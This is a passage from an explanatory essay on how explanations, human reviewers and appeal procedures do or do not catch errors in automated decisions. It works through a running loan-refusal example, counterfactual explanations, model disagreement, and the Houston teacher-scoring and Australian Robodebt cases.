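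Some other medical results are more encouraging, but they need careful reading. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but that gain was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct. Agreeing with it could only help, so the study can't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

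### Checking a language model's reasoning

Readers can overlook mistakes in a language model's reasons even when the text is clear. Written reasons ought to be easier to check than a heatmap or a row of Shapley values, and leading models already score close to the maximum for legibility. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning containing deliberate errors. Omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect, presumably because the text contains nothing to object to. People who spotted an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

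People are also poor judges of which explanation format helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants evaluated a model's answers using reasoning presented in several formats. Simpler step-by-step reasoning helped them notice and locate errors better than the formats they preferred. An organisation that chooses explanation formats based on what staff prefer may therefore choose ones that are less useful for finding errors.

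Links to sources let readers check a model's answer against something other than its own account. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that explanations and links reduced overreliance in some earlier experiments, although few people opened the sources. The study's own participants found written explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was correct or highly confident. Finding an explanation helpful would be most dangerous when the AI is confident but wrong.

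### Are people and AI better together?

The bank's arrangement is based on the assumption that the officer and the network together will do at least as well as the network alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested that assumption by pooling over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the better partner averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average 77.7. Combinations did better than the better partner when that partner was the human, and worse when it was the AI.

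Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies, but only those on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

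*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a trial in which fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the used-car experiment, people rejected the AI's advice 30.5% of the time, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. Even the best group scored only 66.9%, well below the 75% that people would have scored by always following the advice.

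*AutoAnalysis* does contain one result in favour of explanations. Improvements over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The improvement would also be larger if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were.

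Adding a human reviewer to a very accurate model may reduce accuracy. An explanation may recover some of the loss by making the reviewer defer to the model more often, but that is a poor kind of oversight. However, average accuracy counts every error equally, so a reviewer who wrongly overrules the model in several minor cases may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous decision. Few of these experiments were designed to measure that benefit.

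### Designs that have helped

Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the recommendation is one of the better-supported ways to help them catch mistakes. In the apartment experiments, it removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. Researchers call this kind of intervention cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can accept the advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But the same paper mentions a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. Cognitive forcing also takes time and effort that a reviewer with a long queue, or a military operator with seconds to decide, may not be able to spare.

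Explanations can help when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Aisha's officer can't easily check "debt-to-income ratio: −0.07", because he would have to work out her finances himself. If the screen instead listed the debts behind the 50%, with the date of each record, he could check an entry like "car loan, $800 a month, last confirmed 14 months ago" with one phone call.

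Warnings about a specific case can also direct a reviewer's attention, as the message about bathrooms did. A bank could train a second model to flag unusual files. General warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased system's errors in a simulated medical task.

It may help reviewers to question the assumptions behind a language model's advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work feel more demanding. Participants thought a prompt based on "what if" questions was more helpful.

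Another option is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. *AutoAnalysis* found better results with this approach, although this finding is exploratory too. At the bank, the network could estimate the risk while the officer confirmed that the debts and income on the file were current. He would then be looking for mistakes that the network can't detect, since it uses the file without checking it.

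All of these designs depend on the reviewer having something to compare the recommendation with. If the bank's outdated file is the officer's only source, the ratio, the list of debts and the explanation will all match, and he will have no reason to object. Aisha, who has the letter from the car lender, does not review the recommendation.

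## What information lets a person overturn a decision?

Aisha can get the bank's refusal overturned only if she discovers that its file still lists her old car loan and then shows that the mistake changed the decision. Researchers disagree about how much an explanation of the model would help her.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes the best-known case that telling people what would have changed a decision would help them contest it. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to him if he earned £45,000. The lender can say this without revealing how its model works, and the applicant needs no training to understand it.

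European law lets people correct inaccurate records about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues found nothing in it that requires a lender to say which records influenced a decision most. A person contesting a decision might therefore have to check tens of thousands of entries. If a counterfactual shows that a different income would have changed the decision, she can check her income record first, and if the recorded figure is wrong, she has grounds for a challenge.

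This would work for Aisha if the bank told her that a ratio below 38% would have got her the loan. She could work out that her ratio is 30% and conclude that the file must be wrong. But the bank might instead tell her that four more years with her employer would have been enough. Huang and Grote point out that data errors tend to be random, so nothing ensures that the counterfactual she receives is about the faulty entry. They would show her the record and ask her to confirm it. That is better for a file with a dozen entries, but if there were tens of thousands, she would still need a way to know which ones to check.

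### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Even a well-chosen counterfactual does not prove that Aisha should have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that nobody has said when a challenge based on a counterfactual ought to succeed. They ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards, since most disputes never reach a court and the applicant has to persuade the lender itself. Their definitions use these symbols:

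- *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not.
- *x* stands for her true features, and *x̃* for the features on file.
- *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with features *x* would repay, and *p̂* is the model's estimate of it.
- *τ* is the lender's threshold, which is 0.90 at Aisha's bank.

The lender's actual decision, *d̂*(*x̃*), is 1 (approve) if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* and 0 (refuse) otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways.

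A decision is normatively contestable if it is wrong about the facts (*d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y*), meaning that the lender refused someone who would have repaid or approved someone who would not have.

A decision is epistemically contestable if it is wrong given the features used, meaning that a lender that knew the applicant's true features and the true probability would have decided differently. Formally, *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*), where *d*(*x*) is 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ* and 0 otherwise.

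Aisha's file produced an estimate of 0.82. If 94% of people with her true features repay, the bank's refusal is epistemically contestable, because 0.94 is above the threshold. The same is true for anyone else with those features, including the 6% who would default, although the bank is right about the facts when it refuses them. In a different group, 85% would repay. Refusing everyone in that group is epistemically correct, but wrong about the facts for 85 people in every 100. The bank accepted those errors when it set its threshold, so none of the 85 can win by showing that it misapplied its own rule.

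### Why explanations find only an error nearby

Many scholars expect explanations to help people contest decisions by revealing something that clashes with common sense. Using a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, Freiesleben and colleagues found the kind of clash an applicant might hope to discover. Their model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. They picked the most extreme case, and the model was a decision tree that they had let grow without limit. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

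It is common sense that two nearly identical applications should get the same decision. If that holds here, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But its mistake could be approving the larger loan, in which case it was right to refuse the smaller one.

The paper proves the point with a counterexample, in which one number has been changed here so that nobody falls exactly on the threshold. A lender uses a single feature, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people above 0.5 and refuse the rest. Its model instead estimates the probability as 2*x* below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* from 0.5 upwards, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75.

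| | Applicant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Feature *x* | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True probability | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Approve |

A woman who was refused a loan learns that a tiny change would have got it for her. She complains, rightly, that she and someone who differs from her only by that change should get the same decision. But if the lender looked into it, it would find that it should refuse them both.

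LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one file, gives even weaker grounds for overturning a decision. For the German applicant, it put a positive weight on the loan amount, which implies that borrowing more makes repayment more likely. If common sense is right that borrowing more doesn't help, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar files are wrong. But the errors may be too small to change the decision. The applicant would still be refused if the bank's 0.82 should have been 0.86.

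The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule under which the model makes the same decision for nearly all similar files, whatever their other entries. In the German data, one such rule combined the state of the applicant's checking account with a loan term of more than 31 months, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who met it. Someone might object that people with enough savings should get loans of that length. If they are right, the model wrongly refused the ten training applicants who met the rule but had enough savings.

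The argument has an exception when a correct rule about savings covers the applicant herself, because her refusal was then wrong. The paper's counterexample avoids this by using an applicant whom the rule does not cover. But the exception gives little support to the case for explanations, because the rule and the refusal show the error without an Anchor. Rules that reliable are also rare. Even a very high salary doesn't guarantee that an applicant with large debts should get a loan.

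Freiesleben and colleagues arrange the possible findings in four levels, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision, given what the person would really do | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision, given her true features | Incorrect feature values, disagreement among good models |
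| Somewhere contestable | The decision about some similar file | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with correct intuitions |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimate for some similar file | LIME, with correct intuitions |

Almost every model is wrong in some cases, so the two lower levels provide little information about the case in question. All of this assumes the intuitions are correct, but they may not be. For example, a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

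However, an applicant may not need the upper levels to meet Huang and Grote's lower standard, which is enough evidence to start a review. If someone was refused but would have been approved after asking for slightly more money, that would surely justify a second look, even if the reviewer then confirms the refusal.

### Discrimination, and patterns that don't fit the person

A counterfactual can be direct evidence for a complaint about what the model relied on. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and lost out on low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He could use the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness lowered his score and did not affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point. A counterfactual showing that he would have got an interview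 had he belonged to another race might be enough by itself. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical complaints like these, so their case against explanations does not cover them.

It is difficult to get the right counterfactual, meaning a change that would have led to a different decision. A rejected applicant called Kenji might be told that one more year of experience would have been enough, because that is the smallest change, when he would also have got the job if he were white. Huang and Grote think he should be able to use the second fact as well to contest the decision.

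Features can also matter in combination. A woman of colour might still have been rejected if she had been white or if she had been a man, but accepted if she had been a white man. Two features give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones. Finding that a change of race wouldn't have changed the decision doesn't rule out racial discrimination, because a model that isn't given race can still use postcodes as a proxy for it.

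Counterfactuals help less when a model is accurate in general but its pattern doesn't fit the person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual includes the premise he needs to challenge, but he has to know a fair amount of medicine to recognise it.

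### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself: predictive multiplicity, incorrect feature values and neglected overruling evidence.

Suppose a bank measures predictive multiplicity by training 100 models with the same process that produced the one it uses, varying choices such as the random starting point. All 100 perform about equally well. For one refused applicant, 35 of them would approve the loan and 65 would refuse it. At least 35 must be wrong about her, because 65 are wrong if approval is the correct decision given her features, and 35 are wrong if refusal is. If the bank's model is in effect a random pick from models like these, the estimated chance that it is wrong about her is at least 0.35. In general, the estimated lower bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

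This number is the chance that a randomly chosen model errs on this applicant, before anyone knows what that model decided, so it can't be read as the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal was the correct decision, the 35 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the bank was right to refuse her. She would need some other reason to think that approval was correct. Still, because 35 of the models were mistaken, her result depended heavily on which model the bank happened to pick.

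The bound also assumes that the features on file are correct, but Aisha's are not. All 100 models would use the incorrect ratio of 50%, and if they all refused her, the bound would be zero even though the refusal was a mistake.

The bank's model may also not be a random pick. If the bank has good reason to think its model is better than the alternatives, their votes count for less. The comparison models must also come from the same process, and whoever chooses them must do so without looking at the applicant's file. Otherwise the applicant could keep searching until she found models that approved her, and the bank could keep searching for models that rejected her.

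A sample of 100 models is also small, so a share of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The method tends to understate disagreement slightly, especially when the models are evenly split. If the true split were 50–50, the minority in a sample of 100 would average about 46%.

How the bank varies the models can matter more than how many it trains. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were equally likely to go either way. They trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 cases, and the models agreed far too often. Just 200 models came close to the right level of disagreement when each was trained on a different random sample of those cases. A bank that retrained on one fixed dataset could therefore report very little disagreement and unintentionally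 mislead applicants.

The same researchers used court records from the COMPAS dataset to check how much disagreement a small sample of models misses. With 500 decision trees, about 48% of people got at least one conflicting prediction. An exhaustive search found more than 2 million good trees and raised the figure to 52%. A small sample therefore reveals most of the disagreement, but a person can't be sure that no conflicting prediction exists just because the sample didn't contain one. A bank might also dispute which models count as equally good. In the test on artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best.

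Many people contesting a decision would find no similarly accurate model that disagrees with it. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied prisons in Catalonia, which have used a statistical tool since 2009 to predict who will return to prison. They built 78 scorecards of similar accuracy and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and any two agreed on 91% on average. The disagreements were mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern, and also found that disagreement falls disproportionately on minority groups.

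The models could agree and still be wrong. A scorecard that Singh and Castillo optimised for accuracy was wrong about 35% of the people in the test. If the 78 models were wrong about as often, two of them would disagree about 9% of people and make the same mistake about 31%. Many of those shared mistakes were probably unavoidable with the features available. But telling someone affected by such a mistake how many models agreed would only have made the decision look sounder.

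Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, also warn that models can agree and all be wrong. They still find disagreement useful for deciding which cases to send to a human expert. Their score combines how clearly a group of models favours one answer with how much each model's prediction moves when the input changes slightly. With several models instead of one, far fewer errors went unchecked, and only moderately more cases went to the expert.

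Singh and Castillo would go further and give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have won. Compared with the scorecard optimised for accuracy, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43.0% to 27.8%, or about 200 fewer people in the test. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%, or about 77 more people. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2% because most people in the test did not reoffend. A bank that copied the policy would lend to anyone approved by at least one model, and would have to accept more defaults.

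### Correcting the file and running the model again

Incorrect feature values are the evidence that fits Aisha's case. To use them, she needs to see her file and to have what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets her enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's estimates. She enters a ratio of 30% and the estimate rises from 0.82 to, say, 0.94. Together with the letter from the car lender, this shows that the bank's own model would have approved her on the true facts. If the estimate had risen only to 0.88, she would have learned that correcting the record was not enough for approval.

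The proof depends on the model being right about the corrected file, which a bank could deny only by calling its own model unreliable. An applicant who argues from predictive multiplicity accepts the file as correct and questions the model. She can use both arguments, but she should keep them separate.

Huang and Grote doubt that any procedure can pick the one counterfactual a person needs, so they similarly propose letting people test their own, a limited number of times. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a higher test score, and then with a different race, without depending on the employer to choose a revealing answer.

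People would still have to choose their queries carefully. They could start with the most likely explanation, or ask about different kinds of feature, such as demographic and financial ones. Either approach requires some idea of what might be relevant, and Behm may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with the test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with unexplained headaches who can't say which of his habits matter until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that case workers who know the model, the field and the results of earlier challenges could ask these questions. A published summary of the features that usually matter most would also help.

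### Evidence the model never used

Sometimes the file is correct and the models agree, but something outside the file would change the correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. Evidence *E* is overruling if *d*<sub>X</sub>(*x*) ≠ *d*<sub>X,E</sub>(*x*, *e*), meaning that the correct decision given the model's features *X* differs from the correct decision given both *X* and *E*. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and the document's version history. Yaojun's thalassaemia is another example. Overruling evidence is usually as close as anyone can get to showing that a lending decision is wrong about the facts, because repayment lies in the future.

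They support it with the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence, and with a theorem that if the probabilities are exactly right, using more features never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the facts. As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.90 knows only that 92% of its 1,000 applicants would repay. It approves them all and makes 80 mistakes. New evidence then splits the applicants into 500 people with an 89% chance of repaying and 500 with a 95% chance. The bank now makes 470 mistakes, because it refuses the first group, 445 of whom would have repaid, and lends to 25 defaulters in the second.

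The principle still holds if we weigh the errors as the bank does. A threshold of 0.90 implies that one default costs as much as nine good loans turned away. With that weighting, the cost of the bank's mistakes falls from 720 to 670. So more evidence does serve the bank's aims, but it won't necessarily reduce the number of people with a true complaint.

New evidence is hard to use in practice because the bank has no model for it. If another applicant with an estimate of 0.82 brings in a signed contract for a better-paid job, nobody can calculate whether that raises her estimate above 0.90. She has to argue that it does, so the decision becomes a negotiation. The bank may also suspect that applicants bring only the evidence that favours them. Freiesleben and colleagues think a lender should be most open to new evidence when its model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person.

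### Gaming, privacy, secrets and the burden on laypeople

If people know how a model decides, some will change whatever is easiest to change. Huang and Grote cite work suggesting that already privileged people are best placed to do this, so gaming could deepen inequality. Aisha's kind of challenge carries little risk because she has to prove the new figure, but an applicant who learns to ask for 1,382 instead of 1,344 can do so without any proof. A lender could accept queries only about values that the applicant says are true, but then nobody could test for discrimination by changing their race in a query.

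Queries also raise a privacy problem, because an outsider who makes enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. The known protections work only if the number of queries is limited, but tighter limits make an applicant less likely to find the evidence she needs. Huang and Grote would balance privacy against the applicant's need for evidence according to the stakes of the decision.

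When someone reconstructs a lender's model, the lender also loses a trade secret. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that giving people all their data and letting them query the model may expose proprietary information. But the risk depends on what the lender discloses. A count such as 35 out of 100, or a list of Aisha's own debts, reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

The burden on laypeople is harder to remove. According to Huang and Grote, contesting a decision often takes more legal, statistical or specialist knowledge than following advice on how to do better next time. Case workers would supply some of that knowledge, but they would cost money. People need the least expertise when they check their own records. Aisha, for example, needs no statistics to know that she has paid off her car.

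Lenders would also face costs, such as training extra models and answering everyone who sends in new evidence. Small, varied sets of models have been found to work well, which should limit the cost of training. As for the other costs, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if an institution can't afford to support challenges to a decision, it is doubtful whether it should automate that decision at all. They also argue that EU law may already entitle people to much of this information.

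Freiesleben and colleagues' framework works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank would profit from lending to Aisha. When their interests conflict, the applicant depends on the bank to give her access to the file, train the comparison models and count the disagreements. Freiesleben and colleagues do not say who should provide the evidence in that case.

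## How does missing transparency stop errors from being corrected?

Aisha's letter from the car lender can get the refusal overturned only if it reaches someone at the bank with the authority to reopen her file. Before that, she has to learn that the refusal came from a scoring system, find out what counted against her and decide that an appeal is worth the effort. If the bank withholds information, even unintentionally, she may give up at any of these points.

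### The stages of the correction loop

For the bank to correct its mistake fully, five things have to happen:

1. Aisha learns that the bank used a scoring system. If the letter reads like a manager's personal judgment, she has little reason to suspect that a computer relied on an old entry.
2. She gets reasons that she can check, which in her case must include the recorded figure of 50%.
3. She appeals. This takes time and some hope of winning, and the house may be sold before the bank replies.
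4. Someone reviews the case properly and reverses the decision. The reviewer has to look at the letter itself and be able to overrule the system. A clerk who runs the same file through the same model will get 0.82 again.
5. The bank repairs the cause. It corrects her file, finds out why nobody recorded the final payment and looks for other customers with the same problem.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 wrong decisions. The pass rates in this table are invented.

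| Stage | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the bank used a system | 80% | 800 |
| Get reasons they can check | 50% | 400 |
| Appeal | 30% | 120 |
| Get a proper review and a reversal | 60% | 72 |

Of the 1,000 wrong decisions, the bank reverses 72 and leaves 928 in place. The shares of people who pass each stage multiply, so many errors go uncorrected even when each share is fairly high. If 90% of people passed each stage, the bank would still leave 344 errors uncorrected.

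Improving only the review does little here, because 880 people never appealed. If reviewers corrected every wrong decision that reached them, the number of corrected decisions would rise from 72 to 120. Better reasons could help at two stages, because more people would get reasons they can use, and people who can see a mistake are more likely to appeal. If the share who got usable reasons rose to 80% and the share who then appealed rose to 45%, the bank would reverse about 173 decisions.

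A manager who judged the system by its successful appeals would count 72 errors instead of 1,000. Few complaints can mean that a system is accurate, or that people can't tell when it is wrong.

The repair stage can make up for many of these losses if the errors have a common cause. Suppose ten faults in the bank's records each led to 100 of the wrong decisions. If each person had the same 7.2% chance of a reversal, the chance that none of the 100 decisions caused by a given fault would be reversed is less than one in a thousand. By tracing each reversal to its cause, the bank could find nearly all the faults and correct nearly all 1,000 decisions. But a fault that mainly affects people who seldom appeal, such as those who don't read the bank's language well, could go unnoticed for years. Tracing a one-off clerical error also wouldn't lead the bank to other wrong decisions.

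### How often people appeal and win

Few organisations publish figures on appeals, and those figures rarely separate automated decisions from human ones. Some of the best data come from American health insurance. KFF, a health-policy research group, reported that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers older people, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The insurers therefore overturned, at least partly, about 96 denials per 1,000.

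Appeals were much rarer in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

We can't tell from these figures how many denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win by supplying paperwork that was missing the first time. But if unappealed Medicare Advantage denials would have been overturned only half as often as appealed ones, about 360 in every 1,000 denials went unchallenged when an appeal would have succeeded.

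People who can see their own credit records can find errors in them. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and roughly four in five of those who filed disputes got a change to their report. About 5% of all participants had errors that could have led to worse loan terms. Someone reading a report without expert help might miss more errors.

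### Why wrongful refusals stay hidden

Even if nobody appeals, a bank can discover some of its mistakes later. A default costs the bank money and gives it a reason to find out why it approved the loan, but a wrongful refusal produces no visible loss that would prompt it to check.

Suppose out-of-date records mislead the bank about 40 applicants. For 20 of them, the file omits a debt they have, so the bank approves loans it should have refused. For the other 20, the file includes a debt they have paid off, as Aisha's does, so the bank refuses loans it should have approved. Eight people in the first group default. The bank investigates, finds the missing debts and starts checking for more, but nothing prompts it to check for debts that customers have paid off. The bank learns only from the errors it can see, so it becomes stricter without fixing errors like the one in Aisha's file.

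Retraining the model doesn't solve this. If the bank refuses everyone whose recorded ratio is above 45%, it collects no repayment histories for them, so its new data can't show that the bank is too cautious. Its accuracy figures may look excellent because they cover only the loans it made.

The bank could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This gives direct evidence, but some of those borrowers will default. Credit bureau records may offer cheaper, less direct evidence, because refused applicants sometimes get a similar loan elsewhere and repay it. To find errors like Aisha's, the bank could pick some refusals at random and check the records behind them, without lending any money or waiting for a complaint.

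The same problem arises outside lending. A school that dismisses a good teacher never sees how her next class would have done. When a welfare office demands money that someone doesn't owe and the person pays, the office may even record the payment as a success.

### Houston's secret formula

From 2011, Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to help judge its teachers, and those with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS compared the test progress of each teacher's pupils with the average, then rated the teacher on a five-level scale from well below average to well above. The teachers knew the district used the scores and roughly what they were supposed to measure. But SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so the teachers couldn't check the calculation.

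The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), their expert testified that nobody could verify a score without SAS's proprietary information. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so. The judge noted that a score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and that a teacher would have no way to find out.

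Even a teacher who proved a mistake would have had trouble getting it corrected. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

The judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. He accepted that SAS could keep its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body's use of a secret formula denied people a fair procedure, the remedy was to stop using the formula rather than make the company publish it.

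The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher who had no way to test or challenge them independently, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The case never established how many scores were wrong, so it is unclear whether the formula was fairly accurate or ended the careers of many good teachers.

### Robodebt's simple formula

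The formula in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple enough to work out by hand. Welfare payments there depend on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015, the government divided people's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported. If the average was higher, the government could treat the difference as undeclared income and demand money back.

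This works only if people earn about the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the formula assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

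A letter showing this calculation would have let the student spot the mistake quickly. But in its early letters, the government asked people to check or confirm their income without clearly explaining that it might average the figure. The student could confirm her annual income because it was correct, and so help to create a false debt. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the letters as unclear and found that they omitted the telephone number of the team that could help.

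People who did object often had to find payslips from several years earlier. The burden of proof had moved to them, even though the government had no evidence of what they earned in any particular fortnight. Automation also increased the number of cases. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system could send that many letters in a week.

Everyone affected had a legal right to appeal, and some won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. He decided five cases on this basis. The government did not appeal his rulings, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most people with the same kind of debt never heard of them. The first four stages of the loop worked for a few people, but the government did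 not carry out the repair.

The same thing happened when Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. The government recalculated it as zero, so the court did not need to rule on the method. Lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and announced refunds in 2020.

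When the Federal Court approved a settlement for the victims in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

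Robodebt shows that people may be unable to contest a decision even when the rule behind it is easy to understand. Once the formula was known, its simplicity allowed welfare lawyers and journalists to explain the flaw by early 2017, without source code or a statistician, and later allowed the court to identify the affected debts. Houston's teachers never reached that point. It still took nearly three years to stop Robodebt's averaging, because the people who understood the flaw had no power to end it.

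Replacing Houston's formula with an interpretable model would have removed one obstacle to correcting errors, provided the district published the model. An interpretable model would not have helped in Australia, where the government needed to tell people how it had calculated their debts and apply the tribunal's rulings to everyone.

### Europe's right to see the data and contest the decision

If Aisha lived in the European Union, Article 15 of the GDPR would let her ask the bank for a copy of her personal data, and the bank would normally have a month to respond. She could find the old car loan this way whether a person or an automated system had refused her. If the decision was solely automated and seriously affected her, Article 15 would also entitle her to meaningful information about the logic involved, and Article 22 would let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest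 the decision.

In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's credit scores can themselves be automated decisions. Without that ruling, a bank could have said that an employee made the decision, while the credit agency said that it had only supplied a number. The person might then have had no right to an explanation from either. The roles were similarly split in Houston, where SAS held the formula and the district made the decision.

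In the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court added that a national law can't let trade secrets override the right of access as a general rule. It also suggested that a company might meet its duty with a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation may not reveal which entry is wrong, so it would help Aisha to ask for her data too.

These articles may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would reword Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes the present article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The amendments would turn it into a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change.

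The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. That position becomes law only if they and the European Parliament agree on a final text. Until then, the existing articles apply.

The Commission also proposed to let organisations refuse some access requests as abusive if people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect anyone who requests their file to contest a decision. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

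### The AI Act's right to an explanation

GDPR Article 22 does little for someone like Aisha if a loan officer makes a real decision with the help of a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers this situation by letting people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

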